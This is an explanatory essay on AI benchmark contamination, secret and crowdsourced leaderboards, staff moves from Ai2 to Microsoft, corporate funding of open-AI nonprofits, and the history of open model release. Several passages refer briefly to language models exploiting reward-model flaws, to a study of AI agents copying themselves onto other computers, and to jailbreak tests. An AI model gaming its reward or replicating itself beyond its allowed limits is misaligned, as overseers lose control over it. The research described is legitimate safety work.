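Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in training data, can be unintentional. SWE-bench's answers were in public code long before the benchmark existed. In 2023 Jimenez and colleagues found little sign of contamination, since most models did about equally well on fixes from before and after the start of that year. OpenAI later tested for it by giving GPT-5 the details of each SWE-bench Verified task and having it prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some tasks that could only have come from training. Gemini reproduced one issue and its fix almost exactly from the task's ID number alone.

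Benchmark makers can try to prevent contamination by putting a canary string, a long random code, in every file of a test. A developer can then search its training data for the code and delete every document that contains it. BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that Google researchers assembled with hundreds of outside contributors, made the practice widely known.

There is little evidence on whether labs respect these markers, and some of it is unfavourable. OpenAI said in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally got into the training data, so it left out the model's results on that test. Users later got Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a version of GPT-4 to recite the BIG-bench canary. Both models must have been trained on documents containing the canary, but it may have come from web pages that discuss it rather than from the tasks themselves. Labs rarely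 publish what their filters remove, so outsiders mostly learn about the failures.

A canary also works only if everyone who copies the test includes it, so the filter will miss questions that someone posts on a forum without the code. A canary could not have protected SWE-bench, because the Princeton team had no way to add a code to every existing copy of the projects the benchmark drew on. OpenAI advises benchmark makers to password-protect their files and developers to filter strictly for canaries.

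### FrontierMath and OpenAI's access

A benchmark maker can also keep its questions secret, but then it matters who can see them. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard original mathematics problems by more than 60 mathematicians, in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI presented its o3 model and said the model had solved 25.2% of the problems. The previous best was 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support.

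Many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role. The LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* complained that Epoch had made the mathematicians sign confidentiality agreements and warned them not to email the problems, but had not told them that an AI company could see their work.

In reply, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It also had the solutions, except those to a 50-problem holdout set that Epoch was still finishing. Epoch could test any model on the problems and publish the results, but needed written permission to share the problems with anyone else. The contract had also barred Epoch from naming OpenAI without permission, though Epoch could have told contributors that an AI company was paying. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch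 apologized in the LessWrong discussion and said Epoch should have negotiated harder. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

Several commenters replied that a promise not to train on the problems did not address the main concern. A lab that can run a test whenever it likes can use it on many small experimental models and keep the changes that help, which is far more useful to the lab than an occasional score on a finished model. Some contributors may have thought they were helping to build a warning system, when they were also helping OpenAI improve its models. One commenter who agreed that Epoch had made a mistake still thought that informing the public about AI progress was worth speeding up that progress somewhat.

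Epoch's lead mathematician believed OpenAI's score was genuine but could not vouch for it without an independent test. Epoch later tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, and it scored about 10%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used better supporting software, more computing power or a different selection of problems. Any of these could explain the gap even if OpenAI did not train on the answers.

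Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* discloses that OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath. That version, from June 2026, also dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. Errors in a secret benchmark can go unnoticed for a long time because few people can check it.

Epoch AI has since tried different terms for a newer *FrontierMath* set, Open Problems. The announcement presents 14 questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. A grant from the foundation Schmidt Sciences paid for the work. The questions are public, but Epoch charges for the programs that check solutions and promises everyone the same terms. If a solution passes, buyers must tell Epoch and the mathematician who contributed the problem. Epoch has some leverage because it can refuse access to the programs, but a lab could write its own. The reporting requirement also concerns credit for the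 mathematics rather than the safety of the model.

### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which researchers at UC Berkeley started in 2023, has no fixed questions to leak. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model A beats model B depends on the difference between their ratings:

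P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers, and argued that a few large companies had unfair advantages.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" objected most strongly to private testing on Chatbot Arena. A few companies could enter several unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best result, and Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Choosing the best result can inflate a model's rating by chance. If all 27 versions were equally good and their ratings had random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-rated version would, on average, appear about 20 points better than it was.

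The large companies also got more data. The researchers estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7% and 41 fully open ones shared 8.9%. These prompts and votes are useful for training. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

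The Arena replied that its policy on testing unreleased models was public and open to any company, and that some companies had entered more models than others. It said that publishing scores for models nobody could use made no sense, and that once a model was public, its rating came from new votes. It also pointed out that ArenaHard uses an AI judge, so a higher score on it would not necessarily mean a higher rating from human voters.

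Fresh votes remove most of the benefit of luck, but they don't help if a company has used private tests to learn what voters like, or if the version on the leaderboard differs from the one it releases. Meta, for example, entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, which was not the version it released. Singh and colleagues also have an interest in the outcome, since most of them worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete in the Arena. They acknowledge this, and say they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models rarely appeared. They asked the Arena to publish every score and to cap private entries, for example at three per company at a time.

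The Arena was becoming a business in the same months. Its founders announced a company in April 2025 and raised $100 million in May, with the University of California's investment office among the main backers. They said they needed the money to improve the platform and promised that the leaderboard would stay neutral. But the company began selling evaluation services to AI developers that September, so some of the firms it ranks are now its customers. It has a good reason to stay fair, because developers would not pay for a ranking that nobody trusted. The university project did not sell to the developers it ranked, though it already gave its largest users generous terms.

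### METR's time horizon

Percentage scores become less useful as models approach 100%. METR's time horizon has no such ceiling, because it measures how long a task a model can handle. METR first times skilled people on a range of tasks, most of them in software, then has models attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the formula gives a 50% success rate. With a horizon of 60 minutes and b at 1, a model would succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. That is close to what METR found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in March 2025. Both t and h measure the person's time, and a model may finish much sooner.

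In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the time horizons of public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Unlike much real work, these tasks have answers that can be checked. The measure also gets more expensive as models improve, because timing one person on a 27-hour task takes more than three working days and METR needs many such tasks to fit the curve.

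### Whether safety benchmarks steer labs too

METR uses this measure of ability to warn of danger, and OpenAI did the same with SWE-bench Verified when it added the test to its Preparedness Framework. Other safety benchmarks measure how a model behaves, such as whether it tells the truth or refuses harmful requests. Labs could in principle compete on these as they do on coding benchmarks.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether such benchmarks measure anything separate from general ability. They first combined dozens of models' results on standard capability tests into one score per model, using the single dimension that explained most of the variation between models. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark ranked the models in the same order:

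ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank the same on both measures except that two adjacent models swap places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. A ρ near 1 means that the safety benchmark adds little information beyond the capability score.

"Safetywashing" found that many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, and ETHICS, a set of moral judgments. A lab could improve its scores on these just by building a larger model, then present the result as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to. But more capable models did worse on WMDP, which rates models as safer if they lack knowledge useful for weapons, and scores for flattering the user did not improve with capability.

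A benchmark score that correlates highly with model capability cannot show whether a lab put any extra effort into safety. The benchmark may still be accurate, since a more capable model may really be more truthful. TruthfulQA was one of the most widely reported safety tests, and Hugging Face included it in the Open LLM Leaderboard, but its popularity is therefore only weak evidence that it changed what developers did.

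Safety tests whose scores don't rise with capability would be better evidence, and labs have adopted some of them. OpenAI's 2024 safety report for o1 included StrongREJECT, an academic test of whether users can trick a model into helping with harmful requests, and o1 scored much better than GPT-4o. But Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that standard tests of responsible behaviour were rare among the major developers, although nearly all of them reported the same few capability tests. Customers can therefore compare new models more easily on coding than on safety, and a lab that does badly on a safety test can usually leave out the result.

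Even when labs train for a safety test, the benefit may not extend to ordinary use. Biderman and colleagues cite studies in which models with safety training looked less biased on the usual benchmarks but showed much stronger bias in realistic settings such as medicine.

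## Staff moves to the labs and company funding of nonprofits

When a lab hires a nonprofit's staff, the nonprofit loses those people and whatever know-how never got into its papers, whereas it keeps any corpus or benchmark that a lab copies. In 2026 Ai2 lost much of the team behind its fully open Olmo models to Microsoft.

### Ai2's departures in 2026

On 12 March, Ai2 told its roughly 200 staff that Ali Farhadi, its chief executive since July 2023, would leave the next day. Sophie Lebrecht, the chief operating officer, was also leaving. Peter Clark, a founding member of the institute, took over as interim head. Bill Hilf, who chairs the board, told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that Farhadi wanted to work on AI at the largest scale. Hilf called the cost of doing that with open models "extraordinary" and thought a nonprofit would find it very hard. He said the board had to weigh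 whether philanthropic money was best spent trying to keep pace with companies that spend billions a year on computing.

Later that month Microsoft hired Farhadi, Lebrecht and two of Ai2's research leaders for its Superintelligence team. Hanna Hajishirzi had co-led the Olmo project, and Ranjay Krishna had led Molmo, a family of models that handle images as well as text. Microsoft had set up the Superintelligence team the previous November under Mustafa Suleyman, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025). Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Krishna kept their professorships at the University of Washington.

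By May at least ten people had moved. GeekWire named six more researchers: Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo, Dirk Groeneveld, Pete Walsh, Matt Jordan and Jake Poznanski. Soldaini and Lo had led work on the Dolma corpus, and Groeneveld was first author on the original OLMo paper. Microsoft confirmed the hires and said the group was working on the team's core mission and on post-training. The company wants to depend less on OpenAI's models.

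Ai2 replied that it had seen "a small number of departures" and that its mission had not changed. It pointed to a computing cluster that had just come online. Ten people is about 5% of the staff, which is a small share, but GeekWire called the group the core of the Olmo effort. Microsoft could already download everything Ai2 had published about Olmo. By hiring the team, it also got people who knew which experiments had failed and could do the next round of work in private.

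Ai2's funding was also changing. Paul Allen, the Microsoft co-founder who started Ai2 in 2014, funded it through his company Vulcan, and his estate later took over. Its largest funder is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation created at Allen's request. People familiar with the matter told GeekWire that the foundation was replacing Ai2's annual budget with grants for specific proposals. They expected it to favour practical uses of AI over building open general-purpose models, and GeekWire thought this helped explain why model builders were leaving.

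The foundation answered that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that the foundation was still developing its wider strategy. The sources are anonymous, but at least one of the foundation's other projects fits their account. According to the Allen Institute's *New AI BioDesign accelerator combines experimental biology and artificial intelligence*, the foundation supports a programme at the institute, a separate research centre in Seattle, that will build open models and datasets for designing biological systems. So the foundation is willing to fund open AI models, at least when they have a scientific use.

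Hilf's explanation and the anonymous one are hard to separate, since a funder that finds large models too expensive will naturally prefer applications. Hilf also said that all of Ai2's 2026 programmes were funded, so the institute was not running out of cash when Farhadi left.

Ai2 has continued to release fully open models. The research agent it published on 1 December 2026 has 4 billion parameters, about a hundredth as many as the largest Tülu 3 model. Small models are useful to academics who have few chips, but an institute that had stopped trying to match the labs on size would probably release them too. Ai2 is also looking for outside partners, and has advertised for a *Lead Partnerships Manager, Development and Innovation* who can hold a credible conversation with technical staff at a frontier lab.

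### Founders, volunteers and professors

One of EleutherAI's three founders, Leo Gao, joined OpenAI, where he has published research on how language models exploit flaws in a reward model. The other two, Connor Leahy and Sid Black, co-founded Conjecture. Leahy ran it and became a well-known campaigner against the race to build superhuman AI. Black later moved to the UK AI Security Institute and led a study of whether AI agents could copy themselves onto other computers.

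All three kept working on the dangers of AI, but only Gao did so at a frontier lab. When a member leaves to do alignment research at a lab, that isn't clearly a loss for a group that wants labs to take alignment seriously. This is harder to argue for Microsoft's hiring from Ai2, because it moved people from open to closed model development.

Christoph Schuhmann of LAION told Bloomberg in 2023 that he had turned down job offers from companies because he wanted the project to stay independent. By then, Stability AI had hired two of LAION's researchers.

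The best measurements cover university researchers. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked publication records to US Census employment data for 42,000 AI researchers. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Pay is an obvious reason. In 2021, researchers at the 99th percentile of pay earned $1.94 million in industry and $392,000 in universities, a gap of about $1.55 million, up from about $294,000 twenty years earlier (all in 2015 dollars).

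After a permanent move to industry, researchers published 65% fewer papers a year on average. Their patents rose by 530%, though from a low base, since the chance that a researcher patented anything rose by only 6 percentage points. Their earnings rose by 63% relative to similar researchers who changed jobs within academia. This is good evidence that less of a researcher's work becomes public after the move.

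But Akcigit and colleagues count every job outside a university or college as industry. An Ai2 researcher would already count as working in industry, so the move to Microsoft would not show up as a departure from open science. Their data also miss the recent bidding for staff, because the figures on where people work end in 2019 and those on pay end in 2021.

The share of new AI PhDs from US and Canadian universities going to industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 70% in 2020, according to figures cited in *Irresponsible AI* (Hernandez-Garcia, Volokhova and colleagues, 2025). *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki and colleagues, 2025) found that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to move to industry, and that their work tended to become less novel and less influential afterwards.

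*Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, published on Schneier on Security, estimates that researchers about five years into their careers whose work was among the most cited were 100 times as likely to leave for industry the next year as ten-year veterans with average citations. The estimate comes from a statistical model, and the two groups differ in both career length and citations, so it doesn't show how much each factor matters.

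### Who pays whom

Companies also give money to the organizations whose work they use. This table lists gifts and grants of known size, including some from nonprofits for comparison.

| Payer | Recipient | Amount | When | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Common Crawl | $250,000 | 2023 | Donation |
| Anthropic | Common Crawl | $250,000 | 2023 | Donation |
| Elbaz family foundation | Common Crawl | $1,855,000 | 2020–2024 | Building and maintaining the archive |
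| Ai2 | Common Crawl | $25,000 | 2023 | Research |
| Stanford University | Common Crawl | $100,000 | 2024 | General support |
| National Science Foundation (NSF) and Nvidia | Ai2 | $152 million | Five years, announced in 2025 | Open AI models for science |
| Google | Ai2 | About $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits | Announced November 2026 | An open-source climate model |

An investigation in *The Atlantic*, summarized by the marketing news site PPC Land, made the two labs' gifts to Common Crawl widely known. Common Crawl received $1,297,751 in contributions in 2023, according to tax data compiled by Cause IQ, and OpenAI and Anthropic together supplied about 39% of that. The family of Common Crawl's founder, Gil Elbaz, had provided almost all of its money for the previous 15 years. Grantable's *Commoncrawl Foundation*, which also draws on tax filings, records five grants from the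 family foundation between 2020 and 2024, an average of $371,000 a year. The labs gave more in 2023 than the Elbaz family gives in a typical year. Neither database lists the labs' gifts among Common Crawl's grants, because both track giving by foundations and other nonprofits.

Stability AI supported LAION and EleutherAI largely with computing time. Schuhmann told Bloomberg that Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, joined LAION's Discord chat and offered to pay for computing without conditions. The volunteers were sceptical, but about four weeks later they had access to cloud chips that would normally have cost $9,000 or $10,000. Stability AI later trained Stable Diffusion on LAION's images, so it gained a lot for a small outlay, even though anyone else could have used the same images.

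EleutherAI trained its Pythia models using computing power from Stability AI. When EleutherAI became a nonprofit institute in 2023, its backers included Stability AI, Hugging Face and the design company Canva. Pythia was useful to outside researchers but had little commercial use for Stability AI, whose main product generated images.

Ai2's $152 million project, Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI), is far larger than any of these gifts. The NSF is contributing $75 million, and Nvidia is contributing $77 million, partly in its own hardware and software. Noah Smith, who stayed at Ai2, leads the project. Hajishirzi was one of its co-principal investigators when Microsoft hired her.

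Even this is a small sum beside a frontier lab's income. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the quarter, or about $185 million a day. At that rate, Anthropic takes in the equivalent of the Ai2 project's whole five-year budget in about 20 hours. It still made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, more than three and a half times the project's budget, which helps to explain Hilf's doubts about competing on scale.

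Bishop (2026), in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*, reports that Ai2 will use Google's grant to turn NeuralGCM, an AI weather model that Google built, into an open-source tool for projecting the climate 5 to 50 years ahead. Ai2 plans to add the ocean to the model, make it more reliable in a warmer world and release the code for training it. The work will give the public a climate model and improve Google's own design. The cloud credits also cost Google less than their face value, since Ai2 can spend them only with Google.

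### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

Ai2, EleutherAI and LAION publish on Hugging Face. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, about 86 times its annualized revenue of $150 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*). The site hosts more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, and many developers look there first for an open model.

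Stanciuc attributes much of Hugging Face's popularity to its neutrality, since models there run on many companies' chips and cloud services, including those of Nvidia's competitors. Nvidia also publishes more models and data there than anyone else, and its Nemotron models compete for attention with Ai2's Olmo. After the purchase, the site's owner would have a commercial interest in which models people find and which chips they run them on. It would also be a major funder of Ai2.

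Nvidia has promised to keep Hugging Face open. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that the site would keep supporting models from every developer, and that users could still choose their own software, cloud provider and chips. He also wrote that nobody would need Nvidia hardware to build on the site or run models through it. The announcement doesn't cover how the site will rank models in lists and search results, what it will charge for storage, or how long the promises will last.

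Nvidia has a reason to keep its word, because people who run open models need chips and Nvidia sells most of them. A nonprofit that disliked the new owner could copy its files to another host, but it would lose the visitors who find models by browsing Hugging Face. Many programs also fetch models by their address on the site, and those that use the nonprofit's models would stop working unless someone updated them. Moving would be much harder for a small group than for a company like Google, which can distribute models through its own services.

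Nvidia's $12.9 billion deal for Hugging Face had not closed by early December. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a US Justice Department inquiry into whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and could use it to hurt rivals. The companies still need regulators' approval, according to *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026). Up to $1 billion of the price is for retaining Hugging Face's employees.

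### Whether company money bends research

A company can shape a field by funding researchers whose views and methods already suit it and otherwise leaving them alone. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) call this "industrial selection" in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*. Suppose 50 teams study how to make models faster, 50 study the harm that models do, and each team publishes two papers a year. If a company gives every speed team enough money to publish four, two thirds of all the papers will be about speed, though nobody has changed topic or written anything false. Funding and publications also help careers, so the favoured researchers are more likely to reach senior posts and choose the next generation of researchers.

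Bak-Coleman and colleagues take much of their evidence on funding from other industries. Studies that drug and device makers paid for were more likely to report higher effectiveness, and scientists with tobacco industry funding were less likely to link second-hand smoke to lung cancer. Their examples from technology are mostly about research that social media companies did or took part in. For instance, Meta's researchers used a loose standard of statistical significance (p < 0.1) in a study of benefits to users' well-being.

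A collaboration on the 2020 US election used a stricter standard. It estimated that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, with a p-value of 0.015. Correcting for the number of outcomes tested raised the p-value to 0.076, and the researchers did not count the effect as significant. Such corrections are good practice, and the objection is to using a looser standard for good news.

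*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) traced the funding of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. It relied on the papers' acknowledgements, so it will have missed undeclared support. Companies funded about 10% of the papers from 2018 to 2022, while public bodies and nonprofits funded 51%. Of the company-funded papers, 12% were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. Company-funded papers also cited one another slightly more than expected.

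These findings show that company-funded work gets more attention, but not that the money changed anyone's conclusions. Companies may choose teams that were already doing well, and the companies' computing power makes some striking results possible. Gnewuch and Ruas also point out that many conferences rely on company money, so if companies withdrew it, research that no company had chosen to fund would suffer too.

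An effect on what people study is better supported. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites work showing that AI research has narrowed to fewer tasks and methods, especially where companies take part. Nur Ahmed, who studies industry's role in AI research, told MIT Sloan that academics are more likely to follow industry's lead if its benchmarks prevail. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that safety research is affected in a similar way, since work with no obvious product struggles to compete with potentially profitable projects inside a company.

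OpenAI and Anthropic's gifts to Common Crawl seem to have gone to an organization that already agreed with them, rather than to have changed its views. In the year of the gifts, Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, urged the US Copyright Office not "to hinder the development of intelligent machines". That suited the donors, but Elbaz was already defending the archive as fair use in 2012, before either company existed. The gifts may still discourage Common Crawl from changing its position, because doing so would now put a large part of its income at risk.

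Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues urge researchers to consider refusing all money from big tech. That would remove one source of pressure, but Ai2's experience suggests that philanthropic funders have preferences too. If Ai2's main funder is moving away from open general-purpose models, the NSF and Nvidia are helping to preserve work that a charitable foundation would let shrink. Stability AI similarly supported Pythia with computing time. A university that uses Common Crawl also gets the same files as OpenAI.

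In each of these cases the results were, or will be, open to everyone. OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath differed because it bought access to problems and solutions that other labs could not see. Conflicts of interest are greater still when a nonprofit evaluates its donor's products, so some evaluators restrict what they accept from labs. A nonprofit that publishes everything can take a company's money more safely, but it still has to survive if the money stops. Stability AI, for example, was in financial trouble by the time Mostaque resigned in March 2024, about a year after EleutherAI named it as a backer.

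## How the case for open release developed

Nonprofits that publish their models have also had to defend the practice on safety grounds. The argument began in February 2019 over GPT-2, an OpenAI language model.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 8 million web pages, and it could write a page or more of coherent text. OpenAI released a much smaller version and withheld the full model, its training data and its training code. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that people could use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was right. It knew that other groups could reproduce the model, but it wanted to give researchers time to discuss how to publish such work.

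Shevlane's *Artefacts of Intelligence*, a thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, reports that sharing models was routine in the field and that many academics dismissed OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model as a publicity stunt. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching group fast.ai, took the decision more seriously. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard (2019) estimated that another organization could train the model in a month for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. He welcomed the couple of months that withholding it would give people to prepare. But it would also keep the model from small groups, while a government planning a disinformation campaign could easily pay to train its own. Howard thought the public would need the same tools to fight such campaigns, and he ended undecided. *OpenAI Shouldn’t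 Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, sided with OpenAI and rejected the common view that access to AI is good in itself.

OpenAI then released larger versions one at a time, so that people could study each before the next came out. Researchers at Cornell University asked readers how credible they found the text.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility (out of 10) |
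|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The last step added only 0.19 points, which made OpenAI more willing to take it. The company had also seen no strong evidence of misuse. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda for their cause, and OpenAI's own detector caught only about 95% of the full model's output. If 1% of a million posts came from GPT-2 and the detector misjudged 5% of each kind, it would flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones.

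By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None had published a full-size copy, and Hugging Face and Ai2 had adopted staged releases of their own. Soon afterwards Gokaslan and Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published one. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, as Howard had estimated. The students had never worked on language models before, and they reasoned that many others could replicate GPT-2 too. They also reasoned that defenders needed such a model to recognize its output.

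*GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) reported that a comparable model cost about $20 to train by 2024. It quoted Jack Clark, who had worked on GPT-2 at OpenAI, comparing the decision to a trade by an investor who is right about the future but wrong about the timing. The staged release produced useful studies, but nobody can say whether it prevented any harm, because GPT-2 proved too weak to do much.

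### EleutherAI's argument

Connor Leahy was one of the people who tried to copy GPT-2 in 2019, while he was a student. He announced that he would publish his copy but changed his mind after hearing objections. The copy turned out to be poor, but Leahy's *Addendum* (2019) says he still held it back because someone might use it as a shortcut to a stronger model and because releasing it would undermine his message.

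Two years later, Leahy was making the case for release. EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model?* (2021), which he wrote on the group's behalf, defends its plan to publish a model like GPT-3 with three arguments:

1. Important safety research requires access to a large model's weights, and some abilities appear only in large models. Since GPT-3 had not caused a catastrophe, models of its size were safe enough to study before more dangerous ones arrived.
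2. OpenAI did more than 99% of the damage when it published the GPT-3 paper, because the paper showed how simple such a model was to build. Well-funded groups were already copying it, and a tiny minority of dangerous actors would probably cause nearly all the harm.
3. Restricting language models would not protect public debate, which troll farms and social media algorithms already threatened. Leahy compared the models to Photoshop and argued that society should study the attacks and develop defences.

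Leahy concluded that releasing the model would do more good than harm. But he said EleutherAI would not release a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. A model that large would be about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3, and Leahy gave no rule for models between those two sizes.

The prediction that others would build such models came true quickly. The post already listed six, including Huawei's PanGu-α and HyperCLOVA from the South Korean company Naver. The first widely available models of GPT-3's size, Meta's OPT and BigScience's BLOOM, didn't come out until 2022, about two years after the GPT-3 paper. Until then, EleutherAI's own models were among the largest anyone could download, so its releases did change who had access.

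It is harder to judge whether the models added much risk. Leahy offered no data for his claim that a few powerful actors would do most of the harm, and small-time criminals did find a use for the models. In 2023 the security company SlashNext reported that someone was selling WormGPT, a tool for writing fraudulent e-mails that its maker had apparently built on EleutherAI's GPT-J. The criminals might have managed with other software, but the release did reach people who could not have trained a model themselves, the group Leahy played down in his second argument.

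His claim about safety research has held up best. A researcher who can only send questions to a model cannot see its internal calculations. EleutherAI now reports more than 200 papers from its research, many of them on how models work internally, and more than 100 million downloads of its models. These figures measure use, not how much of the research made frontier models safer.

Leahy largely repeated the argument in a 2022 episode of the Open Source Initiative's podcast, *Episode 3*, but he conceded that some of EleutherAI's downstream effects "may not have been a good idea". He also said that human-level AI was coming quite soon and that someone would eventually build a system too dangerous to release. His new company, Conjecture, kept its models private by default.

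Critics saw this as a swing from one extreme to the other. Leahy replied that EleutherAI had never believed in releasing everything, and the limit in the 2021 post supports him. The default did change, however, because EleutherAI worked in public unless it had a reason for secrecy, while Conjecture needed a reason to publish. Leahy now campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI as US director of the advocacy group ControlAI.

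### BigScience's rules and EleutherAI's open workshop

EleutherAI decided what to release project by project. BigScience, whose roughly one thousand participants built BLOOM, agreed on principles before training began. Its ethical charter committed contributors to values such as inclusivity, reproducibility, openness and responsibility, and called for work in many languages because most large models served English speakers best.

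A separate working group on data governance proposed that institutions in different countries host text from their own regions and negotiate with its owners, under common rules set by a shared body. Participants helped choose sources for the languages they knew. The finished corpus covered 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, and about 62% of it came from sources that contributors had selected and documented. The plan to negotiate with owners did not cover the remaining 38%, which came from a filtered version of Common Crawl and was used without asking the people who wrote it.

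BigScience held that the people a model affects should help decide how to build it, and that openness alone does not give them a say. It released BLOOM under a licence that forbids certain harmful uses. This participatory approach gave the project more legitimacy than a handful of volunteers could claim, but it required a large public grant of computing time and extensive coordination.

In October 2022, Phang and colleagues made a different argument, for EleutherAI's practice of doing research in public, which they called "science in the open". They reported that people shared failed experiments and half-formed ideas, which formal papers usually leave out. Newcomers could catch up by searching old conversations, and some with little background in computer science were leading projects within weeks. After members shared VQGAN-CLIP, a program for making images from text, users soon built many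 variants.

Phang and colleagues openly acknowledged the drawbacks. Volunteers lost interest or delivered late. Better-funded labs could take an idea from the chat and publish first without crediting anyone, and EleutherAI sometimes had to cite its own tweets to show where an idea came from. The group could review a model before releasing it, but it could not review every conversation for dangerous information and relied on members' judgment. Phang and colleagues considered the loss of credit acceptable. But it is a serious drawback for a supplier that wants influence over labs, because a lab could benefit from EleutherAI's ideas before there was a dataset or program to attach terms to.

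### Solaiman's gradient

By 2023, developers were releasing models in so many ways that "open" and "closed" no longer described them well. Irene Solaiman, who had worked on GPT-2's release at OpenAI and later joined Hugging Face, proposed a scale of six release options in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

| Release option | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Only what the developer reports | DeepMind's Gopher |
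| Gradual or staged | More capable versions over time | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Use through the developer's own site or app | The image generator Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | A connection for their own software | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights | Meta's OPT |
| Fully open | The weights, data and code | BigScience's BLOOM |

Solaiman's main premise was that as a developer moves down the table, more people can examine the model and contribute different perspectives, but the developer loses control over its use. She concluded that no option is right for every model and that each needs its own safeguards. For example, a company offering an API can cut off an abusive customer, but someone publishing weights has to consider misuse beforehand.

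Staged release is hard to place on the scale because a model's position changes over time. GPT-2 started near the closed end and was later made available for download. Models also differ in ways the scale does not capture. Lambert's *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (2026) adds licences and the cost of running a model to the factors that matter. A free download is of little practical use to a university that cannot afford the chips to run it.

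### The Open Source AI Definition

Some people, such as officials writing an exemption for open-source AI, needed a yes-or-no answer, which a scale could not give them. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024 after two years of consultation. The definition requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must release the weights and code, describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, and say where to obtain any data that is public or for sale. The developer does not have to release the data itself.

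That last point split the open-source movement. Critics such as the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free software, argued that training data shapes a model much as source code shapes a program. Without it, outsiders cannot rebuild the model or check properly for bias and tampering. They feared the definition would let companies call a system open source while withholding its most important part, the training data.

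The OSI replied that developers often cannot legally share data. A hospital may be allowed to train a model on patient records but not to publish them, and a text may be legal to copy in one country but not in another. The OSI argued that requiring every developer to release all its data would confine open-source AI to the few fields with enough shareable material.
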